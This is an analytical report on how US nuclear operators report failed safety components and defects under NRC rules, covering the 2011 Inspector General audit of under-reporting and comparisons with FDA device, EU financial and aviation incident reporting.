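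When a plant loses a safety function, its operator has eight hours to telephone the NRC. The NRC's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50.72, Immediate Notification and 50.73* justified an eight-hour limit for non-emergency events on the grounds that the agency might need to act within the next day, for example by sending a special inspection. The longer limit would also give operators time to describe the event in more detail.

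Under Part 21, an operator meets its obligation to report defects if it evaluates potential defects and makes the appropriate reports under sections 50.72 and 50.73. This spares the operator from reporting the same problem twice, but it is unclear what the operator should do about a defect that Part 21 covers and those sections exempt.

### When a single failure is reportable anyway

The exemption applies only to the safety-function criterion, and a single failed pump may meet another criterion. A plant's technical specifications, which form part of its licence, set out which equipment must work and how long the reactor may run without it. With one of two pumps out of service, the limit is often 72 hours. If the operator cannot repair the pump in time and has to shut the reactor down, it must report the shutdown.

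The operator must also report if the pump was out of order for longer than the limit before anybody noticed. Under the NRC manual, operators can normally assume equipment failed at the time of the test that revealed the problem, unless firm evidence shows it failed earlier. Suppose a technician finds that the pump would not start because someone had left a wire disconnected during maintenance three weeks before. The reactor ran for those three weeks in a condition its licence prohibited, so the event is reportable even if the other pump was ready throughout.

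Operators do report single failures for this reason. In September 2024 one reported that a relief valve had failed to open during a test, which put the plant in a condition prohibited by its technical specifications. The NRC lists that report among event reports that may describe manufacturing defects. The list also includes a July 2024 report from the South Texas Project plant about one inoperable safety injection pump. The operator reported the pump both as a breach of the technical specifications and as a potential loss of safety function.

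A failure can also lose the exemption because of its cause. The NRC manual gives the example of a pump that fails because of improper lubrication. If staff lubricated the backup pump the same way, and engineers reasonably expect that it would have failed before finishing its job, the operator must report the failure. This applies even if the backup started normally in a test, because the plant could not have relied on it.

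### What "could have prevented" means

The NRC's Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, has described the event rules more narrowly than their wording suggests. The office's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) states that sections 50.72 and 50.73 require operators to report "only actual losses of safety function", while Part 21 covers defects that could cause one. Yet a footnote on the same page reproduces the words "could have prevented".

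Three cases show where the two readings part:

| Situation | "Only actual losses" | "Could have prevented" |
|---|---|---|
| One pump fails and the other is ready | Not reportable | Not reportable, because of the exemption |
| Both pumps are dead, but no emergency occurs | Reportable | Reportable |
| Both pumps pass their tests, but an engineer finds a design error that would have stopped both in an accident | Not reportable | Reportable |

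For comparing how the two duties treat a single failed component, the auditors could reasonably summarise the threshold as an actual loss. Because of the exemption, one failed pump is reportable under the safety-function criterion only if the rest of the system could not do the job either. The word "could" in the rule does not help make the failure reportable.

The summary does not cover cases where nothing has broken yet. Section 50.73 expressly includes the discovery of design, analysis and construction inadequacies among the events that may meet the criterion, and an engineer can discover a design error while every pump still runs. The broader reading therefore fits the regulation better. It also fits the aim given in the NRC manual, which is to capture cases where a safety system would have failed to do its job, whether or not it was needed at the time.

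"Actual loss" is ambiguous too. Two failed pumps have lost their safety function even if the reactor never needed them. An operator who thought the phrase required an emergency to occur first would report far too few incidents.

Under this criterion, a telephone notice is required only if the condition could have prevented the safety function at the time of discovery. Section 50.73, which governs written reports, has no such limit and generally covers events from the previous three years. If both pumps were out of order last month and the operator repaired them before learning that the outages had overlapped, it must file a written report but need not telephone under this criterion.

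### One cause that disables several trains

Section 50.73 has two further criteria for failures that share a cause. Neither requires the plant to have lost a whole safety function.

The common-cause criterion applies when a single cause makes two independent trains inoperable in one system, or at least one train inoperable in each of several systems. Suppose a cooling system has three trains, any one of which is enough, and contaminated oil stops two of them. The third train maintains the safety function, so the safety-function criterion does not apply. The operator must still report the event because one cause disabled two trains that the designers had treated as independent.

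The other criterion covers a single cause that could have prevented two or more trains in different systems from performing a safety function, whether or not the trains failed. For example, a relay sticks in the cooling system, and the operator learns that a manufacturing flaw affects the same model in the emergency ventilation system. Even if the ventilation relays still work, the operator has to assess how the flaw could have affected both systems. Under this criterion, the operator does not have to report normal and expected wear, or a shared dependency that naturally follows from the approved design, such as two systems drawing power from the same source.

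The NRC had first proposed something closer to a duty to report single failures. Under the draft described in the Federal Register (2000), an operator would have had to report even a single component, such as a pump, if its ability to do its job was significantly degraded and the same condition could reasonably be expected to affect other components.

Commenters objected that operators would have to screen every component failure, and that the NRC would receive many more reports about events of little significance. According to the Federal Register, the final rule kept the criterion in modified form. The operator now has to find a single cause that could have affected trains in different systems, rather than a degraded component that might have counterparts elsewhere in the plant.

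NRC staff told the Commissioners that the new criterion would be easy to interpret, because operators had used the phrase "could have prevented" successfully for many years. The auditors' summary 11 years later suggests the criterion was less clear than the staff thought. The staff also expected fewer reports overall, because the same revision removed a duty to report conditions outside the plant's design basis.

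### A worked example with two pumps

In a hypothetical plant, two pumps serve the same system, either can do the job alone, and each fails to start on 1 demand in 100.

If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. When one pump has failed, the chance that the other fails is still 1 percent.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as the wrong oil, and that this cause always stops both. Each pump still fails on 1 demand in 100, but the failures now divide into two groups:

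- The shared cause stops both pumps on 10 demands in 10,000.
- Each pump also fails for reasons of its own on 90 demands in 10,000. The chance that both do so at once is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.8 in 10,000.

Both pumps fail on about 11 demands in 10,000, which is 11 times the rate for independent pumps. A given pump fails on 100 demands in 10,000, so once one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 11 percent, compared with 1 percent if the pumps were independent.

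Even if only 1 failure in 100 has a shared cause, both pumps fail on about 2 demands in 10,000, double the independent rate. A third identical pump would not help much against the shared cause. It would reduce the chance of losing every pump from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million if failures were independent, but only from about 10.8 to 10 in 10,000 if a tenth of failures had a cause shared by all three.

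The 11 percent figure applies before anyone checks the backup pump. If the backup starts normally, a shared cause has probably not disabled it yet. But bad oil or soft steel may take weeks to damage a second bearing, so a successful test is weak evidence that the backup will work next month. The operator needs to know why the first pump failed before relying on the backup.

### What one failure can tell other plants

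A plant can inspect its own backup pump within hours, but other plants with the same model may not know they need to inspect theirs. The NRC Office of the Inspector General gives the example of two plants where the same defect causes the same component to fail, but neither plant has a reportable event. One operator reports the defect under Part 21, while the other relies on the event rules and does not report it. If neither reports it, the manufacturer and other operators may not learn of the problem.

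A single plant may also have too few failures to show a pattern. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that 50 plants each have two pumps of the same model and test each pump once a month. The pumps normally fail 1 test in 100, but a bad batch of bearings raises the rate to 3 in 100.

One plant runs 24 tests a year. Its chance of at least one failure is about 21 percent with normal bearings and about 52 percent with bad ones, so an engineer cannot infer much from one failure. Across all 50 plants, the expected number of failures rises from 12 to 36 a year, which would be hard to miss. Yet if each failure occurs while the other pump is ready, the exemption may keep nearly all of them out of the event reports.

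A Part 21 report is better suited to this problem. The company must tell the NRC how many components are affected and where they are, including those it has supplied to other facilities, and report any advice it has given to purchasers. Suppliers of basic components must keep records of their purchasers for ten years after delivery. If a supplier finds a deviation but cannot evaluate it, it has five working days to inform the purchasers or affected operators, who can then evaluate it for their own plants.

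Part 21 still does not cover some failures that other plants would want to know about. A bearing that meets the purchase specification but wears out twice as fast as expected may involve no deviation. Suppliers of ordinary commercial parts are exempt. When a plant uses such a part in a safety system, the company that checks and approves it for that use becomes responsible for identifying and reporting defects, but it may know very little about where else the manufacturer has sold the part.

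### Whether the exemption is justified

The best argument for the exemption is that redundancy exists to deal with single failures. NRC design rules generally require a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. Designers plan for a plant to have one failed pump and one working pump, and the technical specifications limit how long it may stay in that condition. If the operator had to report each of these failures as an event, the reports would often describe a system that had worked as designed.

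The volume of reports is also a fair concern. A reactor has thousands of components, and its operators test many of them regularly. The Inspector General's auditors read the control-room logs of three reactors and found several unreported failures for each reported one. Engineers who write hundreds of full reports about worn bearings have less time to investigate the cause of the wear.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US operators fund, collects data on equipment failures from its members, so an operator can warn other plants without sending the NRC an event report. However, the NRC and the public have less access to this data, and an operator does not break the event rules by leaving an exempt failure out of it.

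The exemption relies on the backup pump for protection, but the backup protects much less if the same cause can stop both pumps. In the worked example, the chance of losing both is 11 times what an operator would estimate by assuming the failures are independent. The common-cause criteria address this only after the operator has identified the shared cause. An operator that wrongly concludes a bearing failed at random will not report the failure.

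The objection about screening is weaker than it looked in 2000. An operator already has to consider the cause of a failure to decide whether the backup was operable and whether a common-cause criterion applies. The exemption mainly saves the work of writing and reading full reports. That is a good reason to spare operators a 60-day report on each failed pump, but a much weaker reason to keep no shared record of the failure. A line giving the part, the model and the suspected cause would take minutes to write and would let an engineer at another plant spot a match.

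The exemption is easiest to defend when the operator has found a cause that affects only one component, such as a cable damaged during maintenance, and hardest when the cause is unknown. A separate question is how to count similar failures, and whether several should be reportable together even if each is exempt alone.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now rewriting both sets of rules. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists more than two dozen resulting rulemakings, including one that covers Parts 21 and 50.

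Only a minor change to Part 21 had taken effect by early October 2026. In December 2025 the NRC published the Sunset Rule, effective January 8, 2026, which attached expiry dates to some of its regulations (Federal Register, 2025). The section of Part 21 that lets only the General Counsel issue binding interpretations will lapse on January 8, 2027 unless the NRC extends it. A lapse would not change what companies must report, but an operator who disagrees with the staff's reading of Part 21 would lose a useful argument.

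The wording on single failures has not changed, and the NRC last amended section 50.73 in 2007. The eCFR text of Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework for reactors, also uses the phrase "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety functions". The NRC completed Part 53 in March 2026, so the difficulty with "could" will carry over to plants licensed under it.

gHale (2026) reported in September, in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, that the NRC was proposing a larger revision that would clarify and update the reporting of defects, update the rules on non-emergency events, and reduce routine reporting. The changes would apply to existing and new plants, and the public would have 30 days to comment after publication. Either of the first two changes could alter how operators treat a single failed component.

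The executive order set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which uses NRC planning data, gave March 31, 2027 as the expected date for this rule. Until a final rule takes effect, an operator with a failed pump has to apply the existing exemption and check separately for a defect under Part 21.

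## How guidance led US reactor operators to under-report

When a manufacturing defect stops one pump and its backup is ready, the event rules usually exempt the failure, but Part 21 may still require the operator to report the defect. Many operators checked only the event rules, and they could cite the NRC's own texts in support, including a sentence in Part 21. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the practice in 2010 and published its audit in March 2011.

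### What the auditors found

The audit came after NRC inspectors at one plant found defects in mid-2009 that the operator appeared not to have reported. NRC staff then began rereading operators' event reports for signs of other unreported defects.

The auditors worked from July to December 2010. They interviewed NRC managers, staff and inspectors, along with officials from some operators. They also read event reports and defect reports from June 2009 to June 2010, and the control-room logs of three reactors for the last quarter of 2009.

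NRC staff had already identified 24 event reports, from December 2009 to September 2010, that had Part 21 implications but no report under Part 21. The auditors searched separately and found 11 event reports that seemed to describe reportable defects, with no sign that the operator had evaluated them under Part 21. They asked NRC staff to check the 11. The staff agreed about five, and for the other six they either disagreed or could not tell from the event report. An event report need not include the purchase specification, and without it a reader often cannot tell whether a broken part differed from what the plant had ordered.

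The two searches covered overlapping periods, so the 24 and the 11 cannot simply be added. Both started from failures that operators had already reported as events, so the NRC knew about these failures, though perhaps not that other plants might have the same faulty part. Neither search could count defects behind failures that the event rules exempt, and most of the missing reports would concern those defects.

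The unreported failures in the control-room logs do not fill this gap, because equipment also fails through ordinary wear and poor maintenance, and the auditors did not establish how many of the logged failures involved a defect. The sample was also small, covering three reactors over three months.

The interviews gave clearer evidence. Four of the seven senior resident inspectors interviewed said that operators would check whether a defective component had caused a reportable event and, if it had not, would not evaluate the defect under Part 21. Some industry representatives confirmed that this was their standard practice. The auditors concluded that the practice was standard for the operators of at least 28 percent of the fleet, or about 29 of the 104 reactors then running. The figure measures company policy, so it does not show how many defects went unreported.

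The auditors also counted the Part 21 reports operators had filed each year since 1998 and found a steep fall after 2001. Operators may have been leaving out defects, or they may have been sending fewer unnecessary reports. The second explanation is plausible because many earlier entries in the NRC's defect log did not qualify as Part 21 reports. In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC Management of Reporting Requirements Under 10 CFR Part 21* (1990), auditors found that 93 of the 182 entries for 1989 did not meet the requirements. Many were follow-up letters or concerned defects that nobody had yet confirmed.

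The 2011 audit did not link any unreported defect to an accident or measure the effect on safety. The auditors wrote only that the margin of safety "could be reduced". Lochbaum (2011) praised the audit in *Inspector General Faults NRC for Not Enforcing Safety Regulations*, published on the website of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. He also pointed out that every operator has inspection and testing programmes that find defective parts, so defect reports are an additional protection.

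### From the statute to "parts on the shelf"

Congress created the duty to report defects in 1974 because faulty components were causing problems across the industry. According to the 1990 review, component failures accounted for more than half of the abnormal occurrences that nuclear plants reported in 1973. Utilities usually could not tell that a sealed, prefabricated part was defective until the plant shut down.

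Section 206, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2022), excuses a director from reporting a defect if the director actually knows that the NRC already has adequate information about it. Congress had therefore dealt with duplicate reports without excusing anyone from reporting a defect the NRC did not know about.

In July 1977, shortly before Part 21 took effect, the NRC held public meetings about the new regulation. It published the questions and answers that October as NUREG-0302. According to NRC staff, the answers were still valid in 2011, but less experienced colleagues seldom used a document that was "35 years old" and hard to navigate. NUREG-0302 also could not cover the provision that later caused the confusion, because the NRC did not add that provision until 1991.

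The 1991 change grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Afterwards the NRC promised to propose clearer reporting rules by August 1980, so that it would learn of problems earlier. An internal memorandum that October listed 12 possible revisions to Part 21. One of the two main concerns was that operators had to report the same problem under several rules.

The commissioners did not approve the first formal proposal that staff sent them in December 1985. In October 1986 they asked the staff to drop every change to Part 21 except a provision that "reporting under 50.55(e) or 50.73 satisfies Part 21". (Section 50.55(e) applies to plants under construction.) An operator that had described a defect in an event report would not have to describe it again. This was consistent with section 206, since the NRC would have received the information either way.

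The final rule came out on July 31, 1991. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991) lists reduced duplication as the first of nine major changes. In a press release (1991), the NRC described the aim as ending cases in which more than one organisation evaluated and reported a defect.

The wording of the new section 21.2(c) went further than the commissioners' request of 1986. Under it, an operator satisfies all its obligations under Part 21 through "evaluation of potential defects and appropriate reporting of defects" under the event rules. The word "appropriate" could mean that the operator must report every defect but may use an event report to do it, or that the operator must report a defect only when the event rules require a report.

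The Commission chose the second meaning in the explanatory statement published with the rule. It wrote that if an event is not reportable under the event rules, "the obligations of Part 21 are met by the evaluation". This removed duplicate reports, but also the only report the NRC would have received about a defective pump with a working backup.

The Commission had wanted to mention a 60-day period for evaluating defects only in the text explaining the rule. In November 1990 the NRC's General Counsel's office advised that a period mentioned only there "would have no binding effect as a deadline", and the NRC then put a time limit in the rule itself. The sentence about non-reportable events stayed in the explanation, so by the same reasoning it could not change anyone's duty on its own, though it was still strong evidence of what the Commission meant by an ambiguous word.

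NRC staff narrowed the duty again in October 2000, in a new edition of their reporting manual, NUREG-1022. The 115-page edition covered Part 21 in three paragraphs. Staff wrote that the only case in which a defect might be reportable under Part 21 but not under the event rules "would involve parts on the shelf", meaning spares not yet installed.

The staff probably reasoned that an installed part can cause an event, which brings it under the event rules, while a spare cannot. But the event rules don't require operators to report every failure they cover. In the same month, the NRC published the final event rule without the draft's requirement to report a single degraded component, according to the Federal Register's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000). An operator that followed the manual then had no reason to report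 a defective pump with a working backup, unless the failure met another event criterion.

| Text | Legal status | A defective pump in service, with its backup ready |
|---|---|---|
| Section 206 (1974) | Statute | Report if the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, unless the NRC already has the information |
| Part 21 (1977) | Regulation | Evaluate the fault, and report it if it meets the definition of a defect |
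| Section 21.2(c) (1991) | Regulation | Evaluation and "appropriate reporting" under the event rules are enough |
| Explanatory statement (1991) | The Commission's explanation of the rule | No report if the event rules do not require one |
| NUREG-1022 (2000) | Staff guidance | No separate defect report, because only spares need one |

### The operators' case

The operators had good arguments. Section 21.2(c) is part of a binding regulation and expressly covers both the company's own duty and the personal responsibility of directors under section 206. The Commission had explained the provision, and its staff had repeated that explanation in the manual that operators used every day.

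Some NRC inspectors read the rules the same way. One resident inspector told the auditors that an evaluation under the event rules fulfilled an operator's Part 21 obligations. Another thought Part 21 was more the supplier's responsibility than the operator's.

The 24 event reports NRC staff had identified are also weaker evidence of violations than they appear. On either reading of section 21.2(c), an operator may report a defect through an event report. If the report described the faulty part well enough for the NRC to recognise the defect, the operator could argue that it had met its duty to report. The auditors had a better case against operators that checked the event rules, found that those rules required no report, and sent the NRC nothing.

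Section 206 is the main difficulty for those operators. Congress let the NRC define a defect by regulation, but the section excuses an operator from reporting only when the NRC already has adequate information. An operator that evaluates a defect privately and files nothing has not informed the NRC. The auditors concluded that the regulation and guidance were unclear and, as many people read them, contradicted the statute. If the question reached a court now, the judges would interpret section 206 without deferring to the NRC.

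The operators reported less than the statute required, but most of them probably complied with the regulation as the Commission had explained it. The NRC was mainly responsible for the difference between the two standards, since it wrote both the regulation and the guidance.

### Why the NRC did not cite operators

NRC inspectors had found possible violations, and regional offices asked managers at headquarters for a clear position on how to handle them. The managers replied that the requirements were hard to clarify because people had interpreted Part 21 and its guidance in several ways. One possible violation had already gone unresolved for two years.

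Until the texts were fixed, the agency chose not to cite or fine operators for failing to report defects. It had not fined a reactor operator or taken significant enforcement action over such a failure in at least eight years.

The decision is understandable, because an operator facing a fine could have cited the NRC's own manual to argue that it lacked fair notice. Section 206 also penalises only people who "knowingly and consciously" fail to give notice, which would be hard to prove against a director who had followed that manual.

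Without citations, operators had little reason to change their practice, and no dispute arose in which a judge might have settled the meaning of section 21.2(c). The NRC was also unlikely to find new cases, because its routine inspection programme for reactors did not require inspectors to check how operators reported defects. The agency had a procedure for such checks, but senior resident inspectors told the auditors that nothing in the programme prompted them to use it.

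### Guidance in place of a new rule

The auditors recommended that the NRC:

- revise Part 21 to conform fully with section 206
- quickly publish interim guidance on defect reporting
- correct the parts of NUREG-1022 that conflicted with the statute and Part 21
- review, update and reissue NUREG-0302
- add its procedure for inspecting defect reporting to the routine inspection programme

NRC managers said the audit would help to add clarity and chose not to comment formally.

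The recommendations on the NUREG-1022 manual and on inspections were the easiest to carry out. Staff published a draft new edition of the manual for comment in autumn 2011. Their later status reports list both recommendations as closed and cite a December 2012 memorandum for the one on the manual.

The NRC spent longer trying to revise Part 21 itself, and eventually dropped the effort. In September 2011 staff gave the commissioners a plan for preparing the revision, and an internal working group identified 25 possible improvements. In 2014 the NRC began an efficiency drive called Project Aim. Uhle (2016) told the Inspector General's office in *Status of Recommendations* that staff had put the Part 21 revision on a "shed list" of work to drop, and that the commissioners had agreed on April 13, 2016. The commissioners also told staff to monitor the effects of the cuts and report back if anything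 needed adjusting.

The NRC relied instead on guidance written by the industry. In February 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute submitted NEI 14-09, its guidelines for implementing Part 21. NRC staff found that it described an acceptable way to comply and planned for it to replace NUREG-0302. They also planned a regulatory guide, which is how the NRC formally tells companies which methods its staff will accept. In 2016 they expected to issue a draft by March 2017. Ordaz (2017), in *Status of Recommendations*, moved the draft to summer 2017 and the final version to spring 2018.

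The Inspector General's office agreed that this work supported the intent of its first recommendation, although that recommendation had been to revise the regulation. Better guidance can help an engineer decide whether a fault meets the definition of a defect and may make practice more consistent between plants. It cannot remove section 21.2(c) or settle whether an operator may rely on that section and report nothing. NEI 14-09 came from an association whose members must file the reports, although NRC staff reviewed it and planned to invite public comment on their own guide.

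### The counterfeit pump shaft

Complaints about counterfeit parts led to another investigation, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022). In it, an unnamed NRC official described an emergency water pump whose shaft had snapped after a very short time in service. The operator investigated and confirmed that the shaft was counterfeit, but did not report it to the NRC. The operator's compliance manager repeated the "parts on the shelf" reading, saying that Part 21 applied only if somebody discovered a counterfeit part before installing it.

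The official asked the agency's specialists about the case. They told him that recent interpretations by the General Counsel's office let operators use event reports for parts that had failed in service. An operator that had evaluated the failure under section 50.73 did not need to report it under Part 21, even if section 50.73 did not require a report either. The staff responsible for Part 21 shared his concern but told him to stop treating the case as a violation. They said they had started a rulemaking to restore the original intent of Part 21. The agency later ended that rulemaking to save money.

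If that account is right, the operators' position had become stronger, because the General Counsel's written interpretations bind the Commission. But the official described the interpretations second-hand, and the investigators did not quote them.

He described another plant where about 15 instruments monitored temperatures for signs of a broken steam line. They began failing much more often, and there was evidence that some repairs had used defective parts. The operator had screened the failures, which occurred over several years, under section 50.73. None was reportable, because none caused a complete loss of a safety function, an emergency shutdown or an outage longer than the licence allowed. The operator said it therefore did not have to screen them under Part 21. The NRC issued a finding of very low safety significance for poor maintenance, but it contained little about the defective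 repairs.

The investigators also found that the number of Part 21 reports from operating plants had fallen by at least half since 2011. Plant closures explain only a small part of the drop, because the number of reactors fell by only about a tenth. A source at one operator estimated that two or three times a year his company received parts that warranted screening under Part 21, yet the investigators found no Part 21 report from that company in the NRC's document system. Screening does not always reveal a defect, so the absence of reports does not prove that the company broke the rule.

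Nobody knows how many counterfeit parts are in US plants, though the NRC considers the number relatively small. The investigators sampled four plants, one in each NRC region, and found that three did not track counterfeit parts in the programmes they use to correct faults. Operators' records therefore cannot confirm the NRC's view.

### The rule in 2026

Section 21.2(c) is still in force. The NRC amended it in March 2026 to add the event rules for reactors licensed under Part 53 but left the phrase "appropriate reporting of defects" unchanged. Operators of those reactors can therefore make the same argument for filing nothing.

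The planned guide on defect reporting is now available as Regulatory Guide 1.234. The NRC's *Evaluating Deviations and Reporting Defects and Noncompliance* (2024) announced the guide's first revision, which describes methods that NRC staff consider acceptable. The agency's proposed overhaul of its reporting rules could resolve the conflict between section 21.2(c) and the statute, depending on the final wording.

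An operator that finds a defect in a pump with a working backup can still cite section 21.2(c) as a reason not to report it, but its directors would then be relying on a regulation that may excuse more non-reporting than section 206 allows. It is safer to evaluate the defect under Part 21 as well and report it if it qualifies, since neither reading of the rule forbids a report.

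## Counting near misses and repeated failures

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose one stops without sounding its alarm, and a nurse notices before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer probably still has to report the failure to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. US reactor operators, by contrast, usually don't have to report a single failed pump if a backup was ready.

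A reporting threshold based on harm would leave out failures that cause no harm. Medical-device law covers them when the same fault could cause harm if it happened again. EU financial law adds small incidents together, and aviation law lists events that people must report even if nobody was hurt.

### A device fault that hurt nobody

Part 803 of the FDA's regulations is the binding text for medical devices. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), it defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A manufacturer must report a malfunction if the same device, or a similar one it sells, "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" should the malfunction recur. The current eCFR text applies the same test to importers.

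The FDA's guidance document *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) states that the agency presumes a malfunction that has happened once will happen again. Under this presumption, the manufacturer cannot dismiss the fault as a fluke and only has to judge how dangerous a recurrence would be.

The guidance also gives "likely" a broader meaning than in ordinary speech. It repeats the FDA's explanation of its 1995 rule, which treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance that a recurrence would kill or seriously injure someone is "not remote". If a recurrence would seriously injure 1 patient in 50, few people would call that injury likely, but the chance is not remote. A manufacturer that used the everyday meaning would therefore report far too few malfunctions.

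A malfunction is also reportable under the guidance if, for example, the device can no longer perform its essential function and this could contribute to a death or serious injury. The silent infusion pump probably meets that description. Repairing the fault during routine maintenance does not remove the duty to report it.

The manufacturer must report within 30 calendar days of the day any of its employees becomes aware of a reportable event. It has only five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A manager may discover such a risk from a trend across many complaints, in which case the five days start from that discovery.

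Under Part 803, a manufacturer does not have to report a malfunction if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause death or serious injury. The manufacturer must keep the information behind that conclusion. It also does not have to report an event caused only by user error if no death or serious injury resulted.

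A larger gap is that hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries. If a nurse sees the pump stop but nobody at the hospital tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer has nothing to evaluate.

### When the manufacturer can stop reporting

Some malfunctions seem harmless until one of them injures a patient. Once that has happened, the FDA presumes that the malfunction is likely to cause death or serious injury again, and the manufacturer has to report every further case. Under the guidance, the presumption lapses in either of two situations:

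- Two years pass without another death or serious injury in which the malfunction played a part.
- The manufacturer can show with valid data that the likelihood of another death or serious injury is remote.

If the last serious injury occurred on June 10, 2024, the presumption could lapse on June 10, 2026. The FDA recommends that the company then send the agency a signed notice with a summary of the data and the reasons for stopping its reports. A company that wants to stop sooner can request an exemption, but the agency expects it to keep reporting until the exemption is granted.

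Citeline's *Two-Year Medical Device Reporting Window Retained In New FDA Final MDR Guidance* notes that the provision is known as the "two-year rule". It is not legally a rule. The FDA first published it in guidance in 1997, and the cover of the 2016 edition states that the guidance does not bind the agency or the public. The definition of a reportable event in Part 803 contains no two-year period. If a company's own data show after two quiet years that the fault could still easily kill someone, the regulation requires the company to keep reporting. But a company that stops in good faith after two years could at least argue that it lacked fair notice of any stricter reading.

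Two years without a serious injury can also be weak evidence of safety. If a fault recurs 20 times a year and has a 2 percent chance of causing serious injury each time, the chance of 40 recurrences without one is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 percent. The presumption would lapse almost half the time even though the fault was as dangerous as before. The FDA's continuing advice to collect data on the specific device and malfunction is therefore more useful than the two-year period.

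### Three outages that count as one incident

Device law can require a report about a single fault. Banks and other financial firms in the EU have to consider whether several small failures should be counted together. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on their computer systems, requires them to report major incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds for a major incident and is itself binding.

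An incident is major if it affects critical services and also meets at least two thresholds from a list. The thresholds include:

- more than 10 percent of the clients who use the affected service, or more than 100,000 clients
- downtime of more than two hours for systems that support critical or important functions, or an incident lasting more than 24 hours
- costs and losses above €100,000
- an impact in two or more member states
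- damage to the firm's reputation, for example through media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients

Under Article 8(2), incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for recurring incidents every month. The rule exempts microenterprises and certain other small firms.

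At a hypothetical bank, the same faulty software component takes the payment app offline three times. The app supports a critical function, and 500,000 customers use it.

| Outage | Downtime | Cost | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | 50 minutes | €40,000 | 4% |
| March 3 | 60 minutes | €35,000 | 3% |
| May 20 | 45 minutes | €45,000 | 2% |
| Together | 2 hours 35 minutes | €120,000 | At most 9% |

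No single outage meets any threshold. Together, the outages cost more than €100,000 and lasted more than two hours, so the bank has to report them as one major incident. They do not meet the customer threshold even if each outage affected different people.

If a severed cable had caused the May outage, the bank could combine only the first two outages. These total 1 hour 50 minutes and €75,000, so the bank would have nothing to report. It would also have nothing to report if the January outage had happened the previous October, because no six-month period would contain all three outages and neither consecutive pair would reach a threshold.

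The bank might object to adding the downtime, since the app was never unavailable for two hours continuously. Article 8(2) requires the incidents to meet the criteria collectively but does not explain how to combine each measure. Adding the hours is the more natural reading, because the regulation treats the outages as one incident. Even if the downtime is not added, the bank might still have to report the outages if customers complained after each one, since repeated complaints could meet the reputation threshold.

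Whether a bank counts repeated incidents together depends largely on how it describes their cause. An introductory recital in the regulation refers to incidents with a "similar" apparent root cause, but Article 8(2), the operative text, requires the "same" one. A bank that records the January outage as a memory fault and the March outage as a failed update may never add them together, even if one component caused both. The word "apparent" reduces this risk slightly, because it means the bank cannot wait for a complete investigation before comparing the outages.

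A bank that finds a recurring incident files one report with combined figures. The EU reporting rules, as copied by the consultancy Springflod in *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), require firms to give the information "in an aggregated form". Companies under the EU's general cybersecurity rules have a similar duty, with the same six-month period and the same test of cause. But according to Springflod's *Recurring incidents* (2024), their incidents must together meet the financial-loss criterion, so many short outages that cost little would not count.

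Financial firms must also report some events before anyone knows what harm they did. Malicious, unauthorised access to systems that support critical functions is a major incident if it may lead to data losses, even if it meets no other threshold. Firms may choose whether to tell the authorities about a serious cyber threat that has not yet materialised.

### Events that aviation law lists by name

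The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists "any rejected take-off" as a reportable occurrence, whether the pilot stopped because of a failing engine or a false warning light. The list also includes near collisions, bird strikes, potential runway incursions, and fatigue that might affect a crew member's ability to work safely.

One entry is "loss of redundancy of a system". If an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps for the same job and one fails, the failure may have to be reported because only one pump is left. The US reactor rules would usually exempt a comparable failure, since the remaining pump could still do the job. Another entry covers the use of parts of unknown or suspect origin, which would include a counterfeit shaft like the one found in the emergency water pump.

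The list applies the general test in Regulation 376/2014, the EU law on aviation reporting. SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014* summarises the mandatory duty as covering occurrences that endanger an aircraft or a person, or would do so if not corrected. The people concerned have 72 hours to report an occurrence after becoming aware of it, according to the European Parliament. National authorities then have 30 days to enter the report in a shared EU database and two months to send updates after any follow-up, according to *GM to Reg. (EU) No 376/2014 and its IRs*, guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

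When the list names an event, the pilot doesn't have to estimate how bad things might have been. Where an entry requires judgment, two pilots may report differently. Misreading a cockpit display, for example, is reportable only if it "has or could have endangered" someone. A list is also limited to what its drafters thought of. The EU list partly makes up for this with broad entries, including any human error that could have contributed to an accident. The EU regulation also provides for voluntary reports of other safety information.

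The United States also lists events that aircraft operators must report immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. These include in-flight fires and flight control failures. US aviation also has a much larger voluntary channel for reporting mistakes and near misses.

### Limited protection for people who report to NASA

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), taking confidential reports from anyone who has seen a safety problem. The system goes back to a 1974 airline crash. According to *NASA ASRS reports*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the investigation revealed that people in the industry were not sharing information.

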